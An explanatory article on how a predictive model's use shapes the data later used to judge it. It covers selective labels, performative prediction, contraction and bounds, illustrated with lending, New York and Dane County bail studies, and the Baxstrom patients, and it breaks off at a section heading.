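# When an AI system's predictions shape the data that later judges it

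## What does it mean for a prediction to shape its own evidence?

A predictive model is a rule that uses known facts about a case to estimate something not yet known about it. Banks use such models to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan, hospitals to predict which patients are likely to return soon after discharge, and courts to predict whether a defendant released before trial will appear for the hearing. Most of these rules now come from machine learning, in which developers fit the rule to records of past cases instead of writing it by hand. Records of later cases then show whether the rule works. But people act on the estimates, and their actions affect what those later records contain, so the evidence for a model's accuracy can be partly a result of the model's own predictions.

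### How developers train, score and retrain a model

Suppose a lender has files on thousands of past borrowers. Each file contains *features*, such as income and earlier debts, and an *outcome* (also called a *label*), which is whether the borrower repaid or defaulted. A training program adjusts a model until its estimates are as close as possible to the recorded outcomes, by some measure of error such as the average squared difference. Developers then test the model on files they had set aside, and if it does well, the lender starts using it. The model estimates each new applicant's probability of default from their features, and in a fully automated system the lender grants the loan whenever that probability is below a cut-off. The lender later learns whether the borrower repaid. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes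 a cycle in which the new features and outcome can be added to the dataset the lender uses to evaluate the model and to fit its next version, a step called *retraining*.

Two properties matter in the scoring. *Discrimination* is how well the estimates rank cases. It is usually measured by the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted than to a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. *Calibration* is whether the estimated probabilities match what happens. For example, 20% of the borrowers with an estimated risk of 20% should default. A model can have either property without the other. If one borrower in ten defaults, a model that gives everyone a 10% risk is perfectly calibrated overall but does not discriminate at all. Halving every estimate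 of an excellent model would leave its ranking unchanged but ruin its calibration.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) explains that the goal in the theory of supervised learning, the branch of machine learning that fits rules to cases with known outcomes, is to find a rule that does well on a fixed distribution. The distribution is how often each combination of features and outcome occurs, and "fixed" means that it stays the same whichever rule the developers choose. This assumption is harmless for rainfall, since tomorrow's rain does not depend on tonight's forecast. When the data shift after a model goes into use, developers normally retrain it on fresh records, as if the world had changed on its own. If the model caused the shift, retraining carries the model's own effects into its next version, creating a *feedback loop*.

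### Selection, influence and detection

Selection occurs when a prediction determines whose outcomes are observed, and a refused loan is an everyday example. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D’Amour (2025) recalls consulting, as a graduate student, for a company that wanted to know whether machine learning could improve its small loans. Human loan officers had made all the past decisions. D’Amour could check cases where a model would have refused a loan that the officers had approved, because the company had the repayment data, but not cases where it would have approved a loan that the officers had refused, because there was no repayment to observe.

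Researchers call records of this kind *selective labels*. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained on them estimates how likely an outcome is for people with certain features whom a human has already selected. The lender needs that estimate for everyone with those features. The difference matters when the human saw something that was not recorded. For example, if loan officers lent to people with poor credit histories only when a face-to-face meeting went well, the records would make poor credit histories look safer than they are.

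Selection can start before anyone makes a decision. Pagan and colleagues give the example of voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa, which work less well for non-native speakers. If those speakers stop using the product, new data come only from native speakers, and the next version may work even less well for non-native speakers.

Influence is different because the outcome can be observed, but the prediction has changed it. If a navigation service forecasts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road and fill it, so the forecast is *self-defeating*. A video platform's forecast that a visitor will like a clip tends to make itself come true, because the platform displays the clip prominently and the visitor becomes more likely to watch it. Both examples come from Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey of the field, *Performative Prediction* (2023). Pagan and colleagues point out that influence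 creates a feedback loop only when someone reuses the altered outcome, for instance to retrain or evaluate the model.

Detection matters when an outcome is recorded only if somebody looks for it. Injured patients are at higher risk of blood clots in the deep veins, and these clots can be present without symptoms. Some clinicians therefore scan high-risk patients without symptoms, while others do not. HealthExec's *JAMA commentary*, a news report on an article in that medical journal, quotes the physicians Haut and Pronovost, who call the result surveillance bias: "the more you look, the more you find". *Evaluation of surveillance bias* (2013) notes that hospitals whose clinicians scan more do worse on a widely reported measure of quality because they find more clots. If a risk model chooses whom to scan, the patients it flags will have more recorded clots than the rest, even if both groups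 had the same number of clots to begin with.

Pagan and colleagues group predictive policing, which registers crime only where officers patrol, with lending and hiring, because in each the decision controls which data are collected. When scoring a model, it helps to separate selection from detection. A lender that selects applicants knows which ones it turned away. Detection is harder to account for, because a hospital that never scanned a patient may record that patient as free of clots, and the entry looks exactly like that of a patient whose scan was clear.

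### One person, two outcomes

The statistical notation of *potential outcomes* makes it easier to see what is missing in each case. If a decision has two options, 0 and 1, then for any one person, Y(0) is the outcome that would follow option 0, and Y(1) is the outcome that would follow option 1. Only one option happens, so only one outcome is observed. The other is the *counterfactual outcome*.

D’Amour's convention gives the number 0 to the favourable decision. In lending, 0 means granting the loan and 1 means refusing it, and Y(0) equals 1 if the borrower would default and 0 if the borrower would repay. The lender would like to know Y(0) for every applicant. It learns Y(0) only for those it accepts. For the others Y(1) is no help, because someone without a loan has nothing to repay, and the record has a blank where Y(0) should be. (Statisticians can limit what the blanks might hide, by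 methods that need a discussion of their own.)

If option 0 is instead a loan at the standard interest rate and option 1 is a loan at a higher rate, everybody gets a loan and every file has an outcome in it. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a bank estimates that an applicant is risky and charges more, and the extra cost raises the risk of default. For a borrower who paid the higher rate, the file holds Y(1). If that outcome is a default, the file doesn't show whether the borrower would also have defaulted at the standard rate or would have repaid.

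Suppose a model gives each of 100 loan applicants a 30% risk of default. At the standard interest rate 20 of them would default, and at the higher rate 30 would. The prediction would therefore match the outcome only if the lender charged the higher rate.

| What the lender does | Defaults on record | How the 30% estimate looks |
|---|---|---|
| Lends at the standard rate | 20 | Too high |
| Lends at the higher rate | 30 | Exactly right |
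| Refuses all 100 | None, and no repayments either | Untested |

The applicants and the estimate are the same in every row. Only the lender's response differs, and it determines whether the model appears mistaken, appears perfect or goes untested.

As D'Amour explains, the notation requires that a person's outcome depend only on the decision in their own case, not on who or what made that decision or on the decisions in other people's cases. Individual loans come fairly close to meeting this condition, but traffic doesn't, because the length of one driver's journey depends on where the forecast sent all the others.

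### From bank runs to machine learning

Social scientists faced this problem long before anyone trained a model. The sociologist Robert K. Merton named one form of it the self-fulfilling prophecy, a false belief that leads to behaviour that makes it true. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) gives the example of an imaginary bank that is sound in 1932 until a rumour spreads that it cannot pay its depositors. They queue to withdraw their money, which causes the bank to fail. Predictions about Halley's comet, by contrast, do not affect its orbit. Merton was troubled that, after such a prophecy comes true, the prophet "will cite the actual course of events as proof". He also noted the opposite case, a "suicidal prophecy" that changes behaviour so that it fails to come true. The handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) records several later names for the idea, including Karl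 Popper's "Oedipus effect".

Merton used the bank as a parable, but his real subject was race. White trade unionists in the United States kept Black workers out of their unions on the ground that Black workers broke strikes. Shut out of the unions and of many jobs, thousands of Black workers took work from employers whose staff were on strike, which the unionists could then cite as evidence for their claim. To show that exclusion caused the strikebreaking, Merton pointed to industries where unions had admitted Black workers and Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared. He was trying to observe the other potential outcome. The comparison is imperfect, because the unions that admitted Black workers may have differed in other ways from those that did not, but no amount of data from the unions that excluded them could have shown what happened when they were admitted.

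Economists asked whether even a forecaster who made no mistakes could publish a forecast and have it come true. Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued in 1928 that this was impossible in economics because any forecast with enough authority would change the activity it described. Grunberg and Modigliani disagreed in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), as did Herbert Simon in a paper on election forecasts from the same year.

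Their argument has a simple form, given by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner. Let p be the published forecast, a number between 0 and 1, and let R(p) be the outcome after people have heard it. The forecast is correct if R(p) = p. Assume that R is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. If the forecast is 0, the outcome cannot be lower than the forecast, and if the forecast is 1, the outcome cannot be higher. So R(p) must equal p for at least one forecast from 0 to 1.

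Suppose a candidate would win 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. A published lead keeps some supporters at home, so the candidate's share becomes 66% minus a fifth of the forecast. If a pollster publishes 60%, the candidate will get 54% and the forecast will be six points too high, whereas a forecast of 55% will match the result.

The proof establishes that a correct forecast exists, but the forecaster may still be unable to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023) observes in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that the forecaster would have to know the whole of R, including how far the public will believe the forecast. Jordan (1980) used a more general model of an economy under uncertainty in *On the predictability of economic events* and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

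The prospects are better for predictions about individuals. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that an algorithm can efficiently find calibrated predictions however those predictions affect the outcomes, even where outcomes jump. The predictions may have to be partly random. But the paper also shows that a model can pass every such calibration test and still explain none of the variation between people. For example, a lender might give every borrower even odds of default and set terms so harsh that half of them default. Its model would be perfectly calibrated but unable to tell one borrower from another. Someone who saw only the data might conclude, in Perdomo's words, "It's just a great predictor."

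Machine learning researchers took up this problem late, under two names. In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) coined the term "selective labels" for records with missing outcomes. Their main example was bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would return for the hearing only if the judge releases that defendant. In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term *performative prediction* for predictions that change the distribution they are meant to predict. They replaced the fixed distribution assumed in textbooks with one that depends on the model in use, which made it possible to analyze the effects of repeated retraining mathematically.

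### What a good score can mean

If a model's predictions match the records after two years of use, it may have correctly identified borrowers who would have defaulted on any terms. Or its predictions may have influenced the outcomes, as with the 100 applicants at the higher rate. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways of predicting well: learning, which fits the world as it is, and *steering*, which moves the world towards data that are easier to predict. Steering in this sense doesn't require intention, so even a pricing rule that nobody has thought about for years can do it.

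A model's predictions can also keep its errors out of the data. If a model wrongly rates seasonal workers as too risky to lend to and the lender follows it, the lender's files will contain no seasonal workers. Testing the model on those files will miss its worst error, and retraining on them will provide no evidence to correct it. Similarly, if the hospital's model rates a group of patients as safe, nobody scans them, so few clots are recorded and the low estimate looks right.

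A bad score can be as hard to interpret as a good one. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes hospitals that use a model to find patients who are likely to be readmitted, then give those patients extra care. If the care works, the patients stay at home and each one counts as a false alarm. The model's measured accuracy falls even though it helped the hospital prevent readmissions.

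Neither discrimination nor calibration helps here, because both compare the estimate only with the recorded outcome, not with the outcome that would have followed a different decision. More records of the same kind make the figures more precise but no easier to interpret. Cases in which someone went against the model's advice can separate the explanations, such as applicants who got the loan despite a poor score, risky borrowers who paid the standard rate, or patients who had a scan although nobody expected to find anything.

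## How can a model be scored when refused cases have no outcomes?

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The decision depends on a prediction of whether the defendant would, for example, miss a court date or commit a new crime if released. Only released defendants have outcomes on record, so researchers testing whether a model would decide better than the judges have to score it without outcomes for anyone the judges jailed.

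### What the missing outcomes leave open

Suppose judges see 1,000 defendants and release 700, of whom 140 fail to appear in court, a failure rate of 20%. A model would release 600 of the 1,000. The judges released 500 of those 600, and 60 of the 500 failed to appear. The judges jailed the other 100, so nobody knows how many of them would have failed to appear.

| | Model would release | Model would jail |
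|---|---|---|
| Judges released | 500 people, 60 failed | 200 people, 80 failed |
| Judges jailed | 100 people, outcomes unknown | 200 people, outcomes unknown |

An analyst who ignores the 100 people the judges jailed will divide 60 by 500 and report a failure rate of 12%, well below the judges' 20%. But if none of the 100 would have failed, the model's true rate is 60 out of 600, or 10%. If all of them would have failed, it is 160 out of 600, or 26.7%. The judges' rate lies between these two *bounds*, so we can't tell from the records whether the model or the judges do better. The model would match the judges only if 60 of the 100 failed. A rate that high may be realistic, since the judges presumably had some reason to jail these people.

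With a million defendants in the same proportions, the bounds would still be 10% and 26.7%. Statisticians call this *partial identification*. The data narrow the answer to a range, and narrowing it further requires another assumption or a different kind of data.

### Why similar defendants are a poor substitute

One remedy is to estimate the missing outcomes, which is called *imputation*. For each jailed defendant, the analyst finds released defendants with the same age, charge and criminal record, and assumes the jailed defendant would have been as likely to miss court as they were.

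Imputing jailed defendants' outcomes from those of released defendants with identical files works only if the judges' reasons for jailing one and releasing the other had nothing to do with risk. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, give a stylized example where this condition fails. Judges can see that some young defendants have gang tattoos, which the file does not record. The tattoos are a strong sign of risk, and judges never release anyone who has one. Imputation would then give every young defendant the failure rate of those without tattoos.

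Suppose judges release 100 young defendants without tattoos, of whom 20 fail to appear, and jail 50 with tattoos, of whom 30 would have failed to appear. Imputation from the released defendants' 20% rate predicts only 10 failures among the 50. A model that recommended releasing all 150 would be scored as if 30 would fail to appear, when 50 would.

On the other hand, judges may depart from the file for reasons that have nothing to do with risk, such as a bad mood. In that case imputation would be fairly accurate. The dispute over imputation is therefore about how much judges know that the file omits, and the file alone cannot settle it. (Lenders face the same difficulty when they estimate how refused applicants would have repaid.)

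### Borrowing outcomes from lenient judges

*The Selective Labels Problem* proposed *contraction*, a way to score a model without guessing the missing outcomes. It relies on some judges releasing more people than others. If cases reach judges roughly at random, lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. The lenient judges' records then contain outcomes for many people like those the strict judges jail.

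Suppose lenient judges release 900 of their 1,000 defendants, and 198 of the 900 fail to appear. Strict judges release 700 of another 1,000, and 140 fail. To compare a model with the strict judges, an analyst would take these steps:

1. Take the 900 defendants whom the lenient judges released. All of them have outcomes.
2. Rank the 900 by the model's predicted risk.
3. Starting with the riskiest, treat defendants as jailed until only 700 are left.
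4. Count the failures among the 700 and compare the total with the strict judges' 140.

If 100 of the remaining 700 failed to appear, the model would have prevented 40 more failures than the strict judges while releasing as many people. The analyst never has to guess an outcome, because each hypothetical change jails someone a judge had released. The court knows what that person did after release, and a person in jail cannot miss a court date by running away.

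The method can score a rule that is stricter than the lenient judges, but not one that would release people whom those judges jailed. So the most lenient judges must release at least as large a share of people as the rule would, and they must have heard enough cases for the count to be reliable.

Near-random assignment of defendants to judges is just as important. If court staff sent the most dangerous defendants to the strict judges, the model would look better than it is because its caseload would be easier.

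Contraction scores the lenient judges' decisions along with the model's. In the example, the lenient judges had jailed 100 people before the model ranked anybody. If those judges were unusually good at spotting signs of danger that are missing from the file, the model would get credit for their skill. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore assume, in their version of the comparison, that among released defendants with the same predicted risk, those released by lenient judges are about as risky on average as those released by strict judges.

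### Judges and a model in New York

Kleinberg and colleagues applied this reasoning to 758,027 defendants who were arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013 and faced a release decision. State law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear, so the researchers trained their model to predict that outcome. They used gradient-boosted decision trees, a method that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Judges had released 73.6% of the defendants, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear.

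The model had an AUC of 0.707 on released defendants, but the researchers point out that this is little evidence of whether it could improve decisions, which depends on how well judges already decide. Even a weak model could improve on releasing people at random, but a model with a very high AUC could not help judges who already sorted defendants perfectly.

The judges' decisions differed most from the model's predictions for the defendants with the highest predicted risk. Among the riskiest 1%, the model predicted that 62.6% would fail to appear, yet judges released almost half of them. Of those released, 56.3% did fail to appear, so the judges had not identified a low-risk group that the model had missed. They might still have understood the risk and accepted it because they thought only an even higher risk could justify the harm of jail before trial.

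Differences between judges helped separate these explanations. The researchers compared judges only within the same borough, courthouse, year, month and day of the week, where defendants' recorded characteristics did not appear to vary with the judge's leniency. They then sorted the judges into five groups by leniency. The most lenient group released 82.9% of defendants, and the next group released 6.6 percentage points fewer. If the second group had ranked defendants by risk as the model did, but tolerated less risk, all their extra jailings could have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants. Only about a third did, and the rest came from across the range of predicted risk.

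The second most lenient group of judges jailed people at a rate 6.6 percentage points higher than the most lenient group, which reduced failures to appear by 9.9%. According to the contraction analysis, jailing the same number of additional people in order of predicted risk would have reduced failures by 20.1%. By following that order, the judges could have achieved the 9.9% reduction with an increase of only 2.8 percentage points. Averaged over the four stricter groups, jailing by predicted risk would have prevented as many failures with fewer than half as many additional jailings.

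Kleinberg and colleagues tested whether this result arose because the most lenient judges had already screened out defendants who were dangerous in ways the file did not record. They trained a model only on defendants whom the most lenient group had released, then used it to predict outcomes for defendants whom stricter judges had released. If the lenient judges had screened unusually well, the predicted failure rates would have been too low, but they closely matched the observed rates at every level of risk. This is good evidence that the groups of judges did not differ much in how they used unrecorded facts, although it is not direct evidence about the 17.1% of defendants whom even the most lenient group jailed.

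The study's best-known figures come from a more ambitious simulation, in which the model decides every case. It would have reduced failures to appear by 24.7% at the judges' own release rate, or it could have reduced the number of people jailed by 42.0% without any increase in failures to appear. Because the model releases some people whom the judges jailed, the researchers had to impute those people's outcomes, so the problem of the gang tattoos applies here too.

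They responded with bounds. In their harshest case, they imputed outcomes only up to the share of defendants that the most lenient judges released at each level of predicted risk, and assumed that everyone beyond that share would fail. The model kept 58.3% of its reduction in failures and 44.2% of its reduction in jailing, which works out at about 14% fewer failures or 19% fewer people in jail. The bounds leave part of the simulation unchanged because, at the judges' own release rate, most of the model's gain came from jailing high-risk people whom the judges had released and whose outcomes were on record. But even the harshest case assumes that many jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same score.

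The study also tested whether what judges see in the courtroom improves their decisions. The researchers trained a second model to predict the judges' decisions from the file, and released defendants in order of how likely a judge was to release them. This model outperformed the real judges by a wide margin. Kleinberg and colleagues infer that when judges departed from their usual pattern, they did so more often because of noise than because of useful private information. If that is right, the example of gang tattoos does not reflect how judges in New York usually behaved.

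None of these simulations shows what would happen if a court adopted the model, because they assume that judges would always follow it, and they count only the outcomes in the data. Judges might have been trying to prevent violence as well as missed court dates. But the researchers found that the rule that reduced failures to appear by 24.7% also reduced rearrests for violent crimes by 15%, so this particular objection does not explain the result.

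### Estimating beyond the most lenient judge

The economists Arnold, Dobbie and Hull used the near-random assignment of judges to measure racial discrimination in bail decisions. They defined discrimination as a difference in a judge's release rates between white and Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct, written Y(0), where 0 stands for release. Nobody observes Y(0) for defendants in jail, so a researcher has to estimate how often each group would have misbehaved if judges had released all of its members.

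Judges with different release rates make such an estimate possible. In the earlier example, the strict judges released 70% of defendants, and 20% of those released failed to appear. The lenient judges released 90%, and 22% failed to appear. Suppose a third group released 80%, and 21% failed to appear. These three points lie on a line, and extending it to a release rate of 100% gives a failure rate of 23%, or 230 of every 1,000 defendants. The lenient judges recorded 198 failures per 1,000 defendants, so about 32 of the 100 people they jailed would have failed to appear if released.

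The last step is an extrapolation that assumes the line stays straight where there are no data. The final 100 defendants might be far more dangerous than the trend implies. Without that assumption, the lenient judges' records show only that between 198 and 298 of the 1,000 defendants would fail. The strict judges' records give a much wider range, from 140 to 440. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) proves in general that, for cases alike in every respect, the most lenient decision-maker provides the best lower bound.

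Extrapolation also gives the average outcome for a group, not any one person's outcome. Group averages are enough to compare white and Black defendants, but to score a model, an analyst would need the average for the people it would release and would have to repeat the extrapolation for defendants at each level of predicted risk.

### The Dane County trial

An experiment can remove the reliance on lenient judges. A court could hardly release defendants by lottery just to test a model, but it can randomize what the judge sees. This is what happened in Dane County, Wisconsin, in a trial analyzed by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

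At a first hearing in Dane County, the judge chooses between a signature bond, which releases the defendant without a deposit, and cash bail. In a randomly chosen half of the cases, the judge received the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a set of scores for the risk that the defendant will fail to appear, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. The PSA uses criminal history and age, but not race or gender. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation for a signature bond or cash bail.

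Here 0 stands for a signature bond, and Y(0) is what the defendant would do after receiving one. Some defendants pay cash bail and go home, so the file may contain an outcome for them. That outcome is Y(1), not Y(0), as with a borrower who paid the higher interest rate.

Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of error. A *false negative* is a signature bond for someone who then commits a new crime. A *false positive* is cash bail for someone who would have committed no crime if given a signature bond. The records show only the false negatives, because nobody knows which of the people given cash bail would have committed no crime with a signature bond. As a result, the trial can establish only the difference between the number of errors judges make with the score and the number they make without it, not either number itself.

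Suppose each half of a trial has 1,000 defendants, and the results are as follows:

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bonds | 700 | 720 |
| New crimes among them (false negatives) | 140 | 130 |
| No new crime among them | 560 | 590 |
| Needless cash bail (false positives) | N − 560 | N − 590 |

N is the number of defendants per 1,000 who would commit no new crime if they received a signature bond. Nobody knows N, but random assignment makes it the same in both halves, apart from chance. When the analyst subtracts one column from the other, N cancels out. The score has prevented 10 false negatives and 30 false positives, or 40 errors in total.

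This argument assumes nothing about what judges know or how they use it, but it does assume that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision. If a judge told a defendant that the computer had predicted he would run, and this changed the defendant's behavior, N would no longer be the same in both halves. The argument also assumes that seeing scores in some cases doesn't change the judge's decisions in others. The researchers analyzed only first arrests to make this second assumption more plausible.

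D'Amour observes that this result is close to existing practice, since many analysts already compare decision systems by the share of cases they accept and the share of all cases that end in an accepted failure. The difference in errors between two systems can be calculated from those two quantities alone. In the example, failures fall by 10 and releases rise by 20. If both kinds of error count equally, the change in errors is twice the change in failures minus the change in releases, or 2(−10) − 20 = −40.

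The formula adds an explicit weight for each kind of error, which matters because the errors harm different people. In lending, for example, a false negative loses the lender money, while a false positive denies a loan to an applicant who would have repaid it.

### Scoring a model that decides alone

Replacing the judge with the score is harder to evaluate, because the PSA alone did not decide bail for any group of defendants in the trial. The researchers knew what the PSA recommended in every case, but when it recommended a signature bond and the judge imposed cash bail, they could not observe what the defendant would have done if released on a signature bond. Their theorem therefore gives bounds on the difference in errors instead of a single number.

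The 1,000 defendants from the start of this section show where the bounds come from. The model and the judges make the same decision about 700 of them, so any errors there cancel out, even among the 200 whom both would jail and whose outcomes are unknown. The judges released another 200 whom the model would jail. Of these, 80 failed to appear and 120 appeared, so the model makes 40 more errors than the judges in this group. The judges jailed the remaining 100, whom the model would release. If all 100 would have appeared, the judges made 100 errors that the model avoids, so the model makes 60 fewer errors overall. If all 100 would have failed to appear, the model makes 140 more errors overall.

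The range from 60 ahead to 140 behind is 200 errors wide, twice the number of people in dispute, because each of them is an error either for the judges or for the model. D'Amour gives the general rule for a comparison with one group of human decisions:

Width of the bounds = (1 + ℓ) × the share of cases that humans refused and the model would accept.

Here ℓ is the weight given to a false positive relative to a false negative. If the two are weighted equally, ℓ is 1, and the width in the example is 2 × 10%, or 20 percentage points. If the model would accept only 1% of cases against the humans' judgment, the bounds are 2 points wide. If it accepts nobody the humans refused, the bounds have zero width, which contraction achieves on purpose. The hardest models to evaluate are those that would grant loans or release to many people who are currently refused.

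A randomized trial can narrow the range further by combining its two halves. Suppose the model would release 600 defendants in each half. Judges without the score released 500 of them, and 60 failed while 440 did not. Judges with the score released 510, and 80 failed while 430 did not. Because the two groups of 600 differ only by chance, at least 80 of every 600 would fail if released and at least 440 would not. That leaves 80 outcomes uncertain, compared with 100 using only the half without the score and 90 using only the half with it.

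Combining the records further would require knowing how far the two groups of released defendants overlap in kind. Nobody knows this, because no defendant went before the judge both with and without the score. D'Amour explains that Ben-Michael and colleagues' bounds are the tightest possible without further assumptions, and that they improve on the earlier approach of comparing the model only with the most lenient human system.

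### What the trial found

The analysis covered 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present it as an illustration of the method and not as the trial's final result. They focus on new crimes, which were recorded in 25% of cases. In an earlier version of the paper, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) tabulated how often the judge and the PSA agreed:

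| Judge's decision | PSA's recommendation | Cases without the score | Cases with the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 89 | 70 |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | 173 |

Showing the judge the score raised agreement with it from 70% of cases to about 75%, but did not make the judge's decisions measurably more accurate. The differences in false negatives, false positives and total errors were statistically indistinguishable from zero, both overall and for white, non-white, male and female defendants separately. The judge imposed cash bail in about a quarter of cases either way.

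Following the PSA in every case would have produced substantially more needless cash bail than the judge did. The researchers could tell this despite the missing outcomes because the PSA was much stricter. In the half of the trial without the score, the PSA recommended cash bail for 195 people to whom the judge gave signature bonds, and their later behavior was recorded. The judge was stricter than the PSA in only 89 cases. If more than 89 of the 195 stayed out of trouble, the PSA produced more needless bail in that half, even if all 89 would have stayed out of trouble too. For false negatives, the bounds generally didn't settle whether the PSA or the judge did better.

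Which system is preferable overall depends on how bad each type of error is relative to the other. The evidence favored the judge over the PSA if a needless cash bail was at least 1.78 times as bad as a new crime by someone with a signature bond. The evidence was inconclusive at lower ratios, and it did not favor the PSA acting alone at any ratio from 1:100 to 100:1.

The method can score any model that produces a recommendation for each case, even one that played no part in the trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues used it to score Llama 3, an open language model. They gave the model the same information that the PSA used and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. Llama 3 was also harsher than the judge and recommended substantially more needless cash bail in every group of defendants, with no clear difference in false negatives. This result covers one older model and one prompt.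 Researchers could score today's much stronger models on the same records without running another trial.

The researchers also looked for cases where the PSA would help. The best simple rule they found was to give it to the judge only when its scores for missing court and for new crime were relatively high and it also flagged a risk of violence. That rule would have lowered the error rate by only about one percentage point.

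These findings are compatible with the large gains in New York because the studies tested different things. Kleinberg and colleagues held the number of releases constant and tested whether a model could choose better people to release. The PSA's formula recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25%, so the formula could have ranked defendants reasonably well and still been too strict. The New York model was also trained on many more past cases and predicted missed court dates instead of new crimes. The evidence for its gains is weaker in one way, because it depends on assumptions about what judges knew that the randomized trial did not need.

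Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the trial's definition of an error is limited because it considers only what a defendant would do after a signature bond. A defendant might commit the same new crime whether released on a signature bond or after paying cash bail. The analysis would count cash bail as the correct decision for that person, even though it would not have prevented the crime. Accounting for the potential outcomes under both decisions would generally require stronger assumptions.

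Some kinds of defendant may also be jailed by every judge, with or without a score, so comparing judges can't show how those defendants would have behaved if released. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes adding the experts' agreement to the training data when there is reason to think it comes from expertise. A model can then learn what the experts already seem to know. But if the experts all share a mistaken belief, the model will learn that too, and no outcome will contradict it because no such defendants are released. To discover the mistake, someone would have to release people the experts would have jailed, as courts have occasionally forced officials to do.

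## What happened when people who would have been refused were let through?

Johnnie Baxstrom's prison sentence in New York ended in 1961, but the state kept him in a secure hospital for prisoners with mental illness. In 1966 the US Supreme Court ruled that the procedure for keeping him there denied him equal protection of the law. The ruling also applied to other patients, and New York moved 967 people from its maximum-security hospitals to ordinary civil mental hospitals. Steadman (2000) recalls in *From Dangerousness to Risk Assessment of Community Violence* that two psychiatrists had signed court papers for each patient, stating that the patient was mentally ill and dangerous.

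The Baxstrom ruling was a natural experiment, an event outside researchers' control that lets them observe what they otherwise could not. The ruling was based on legal procedure rather than risk, so unlike a lenient judge, it moved even people whom no official would have chosen to move.

### The Baxstrom patients

The sociologists Henry Steadman and Joseph Cocozza followed the patients for four and a half years. Steadman reports in *Employing Psychiatric Predictions of Dangerous Behavior* that only 20% assaulted anyone in that time. The count included any physical attack on another person, even one that caused no injury, unless it was in self-defense. Only 24 of the 967 returned to a secure hospital between 1966 and 1970. Before the ruling, these patients had spent an average of 14 years in prisons and hospitals for the criminally insane.

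For every patient who attacked someone, four did not. Steadman argues that errors of this kind had stayed hidden because there were few opportunities to observe them. If a psychiatrist wrongly calls a patient dangerous, the patient stays locked up and never gets the chance to prove the psychiatrist wrong. The opposite error, releasing a patient who turns out to be dangerous, is very visible. In 1974, after police had arrested two former patients over killings in Albany County, a local newspaper argued that staff who could not recognize dangerous people should not hold jobs that required it.

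Steadman later wrote that others "sometimes heatedly contested" the conclusion that psychiatrists had greatly overpredicted danger. One objection is that most of the patients were middle-aged or older by 1966, and people generally become less violent as they age. The defendants in Steadman and Cocozza's next project were 31 on average. A psychiatrist who overestimated the danger from a 50-year-old after 14 years in institutions might judge a 25-year-old who had just been arrested more accurately. Some of the psychiatrists' judgments may also have been years out of date.

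Another objection is that most of the patients went to civil hospitals, where staff could supervise and treat them, rather than straight home. Their record is still a fair test of whether they needed a maximum-security hospital, and very few did. But it is weak evidence of how dangerous they would have been if New York had released them outright.

The researchers also examined a sample of 98 patients who eventually returned to the community. Police rearrested 20 of them, but half of the convictions were for public intoxication, disorderly conduct or vagrancy. The researchers found that 14 of the 98 had been violent toward other people, including cases that led to a return to hospital instead of an arrest.

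### Why many false positives can come from a useful prediction

Being under 50 and scoring at least 5 on a 15-point scale of criminal history separated the violent patients from the others fairly well. The scale took account of any juvenile record, the number of earlier arrests, convictions for violent crime and the seriousness of the original offense.

| Patients released to the community | Number | Violent after release | Share |
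|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 with a score of 5 or more | 36 | 11 | 31% |
| All others | 62 | 3 | 5% |

Suppose a hospital had predicted violence for the 36 patients in the first row and for nobody else. It would have been wrong about 25 of them and missed 3 violent patients in the second row, making 28 errors in all. If it had predicted that nobody would be violent, it would have made 14 errors, half as many.

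Yet the patients in the first row were about six times as likely to be violent as the others. The rule's AUC works out at about 0.74, well above the 0.5 that chance would give. Detaining the 36 would have prevented almost 80% of the violence, at the price of detaining 25 people who would not have been violent. Whether that price is acceptable is a moral and legal question, and the number of errors cannot answer it. (The figures are also somewhat flattering, because the researchers chose the two cut-offs after seeing how these same 98 patients had behaved.)

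There were many false positives mainly because violence was uncommon, and when an outcome is rare, even an informative warning will usually be a false alarm. The psychiatrists' judgments may still have been informative, but the four-to-one ratio among the 967 patients shows that they were a weak justification for locking up any particular patient for 14 years.

To find out whether the psychiatrists' judgments were informative, a researcher would need to know the assault rate among patients they had considered safe. If that rate were 2%, the psychiatrists would have identified a group with ten times the risk. If it were 20%, calling a patient "dangerous" would have given the court no information. The Baxstrom research could not distinguish these possibilities because psychiatrists had called all 967 patients dangerous.

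### Comparing flagged people with the rest

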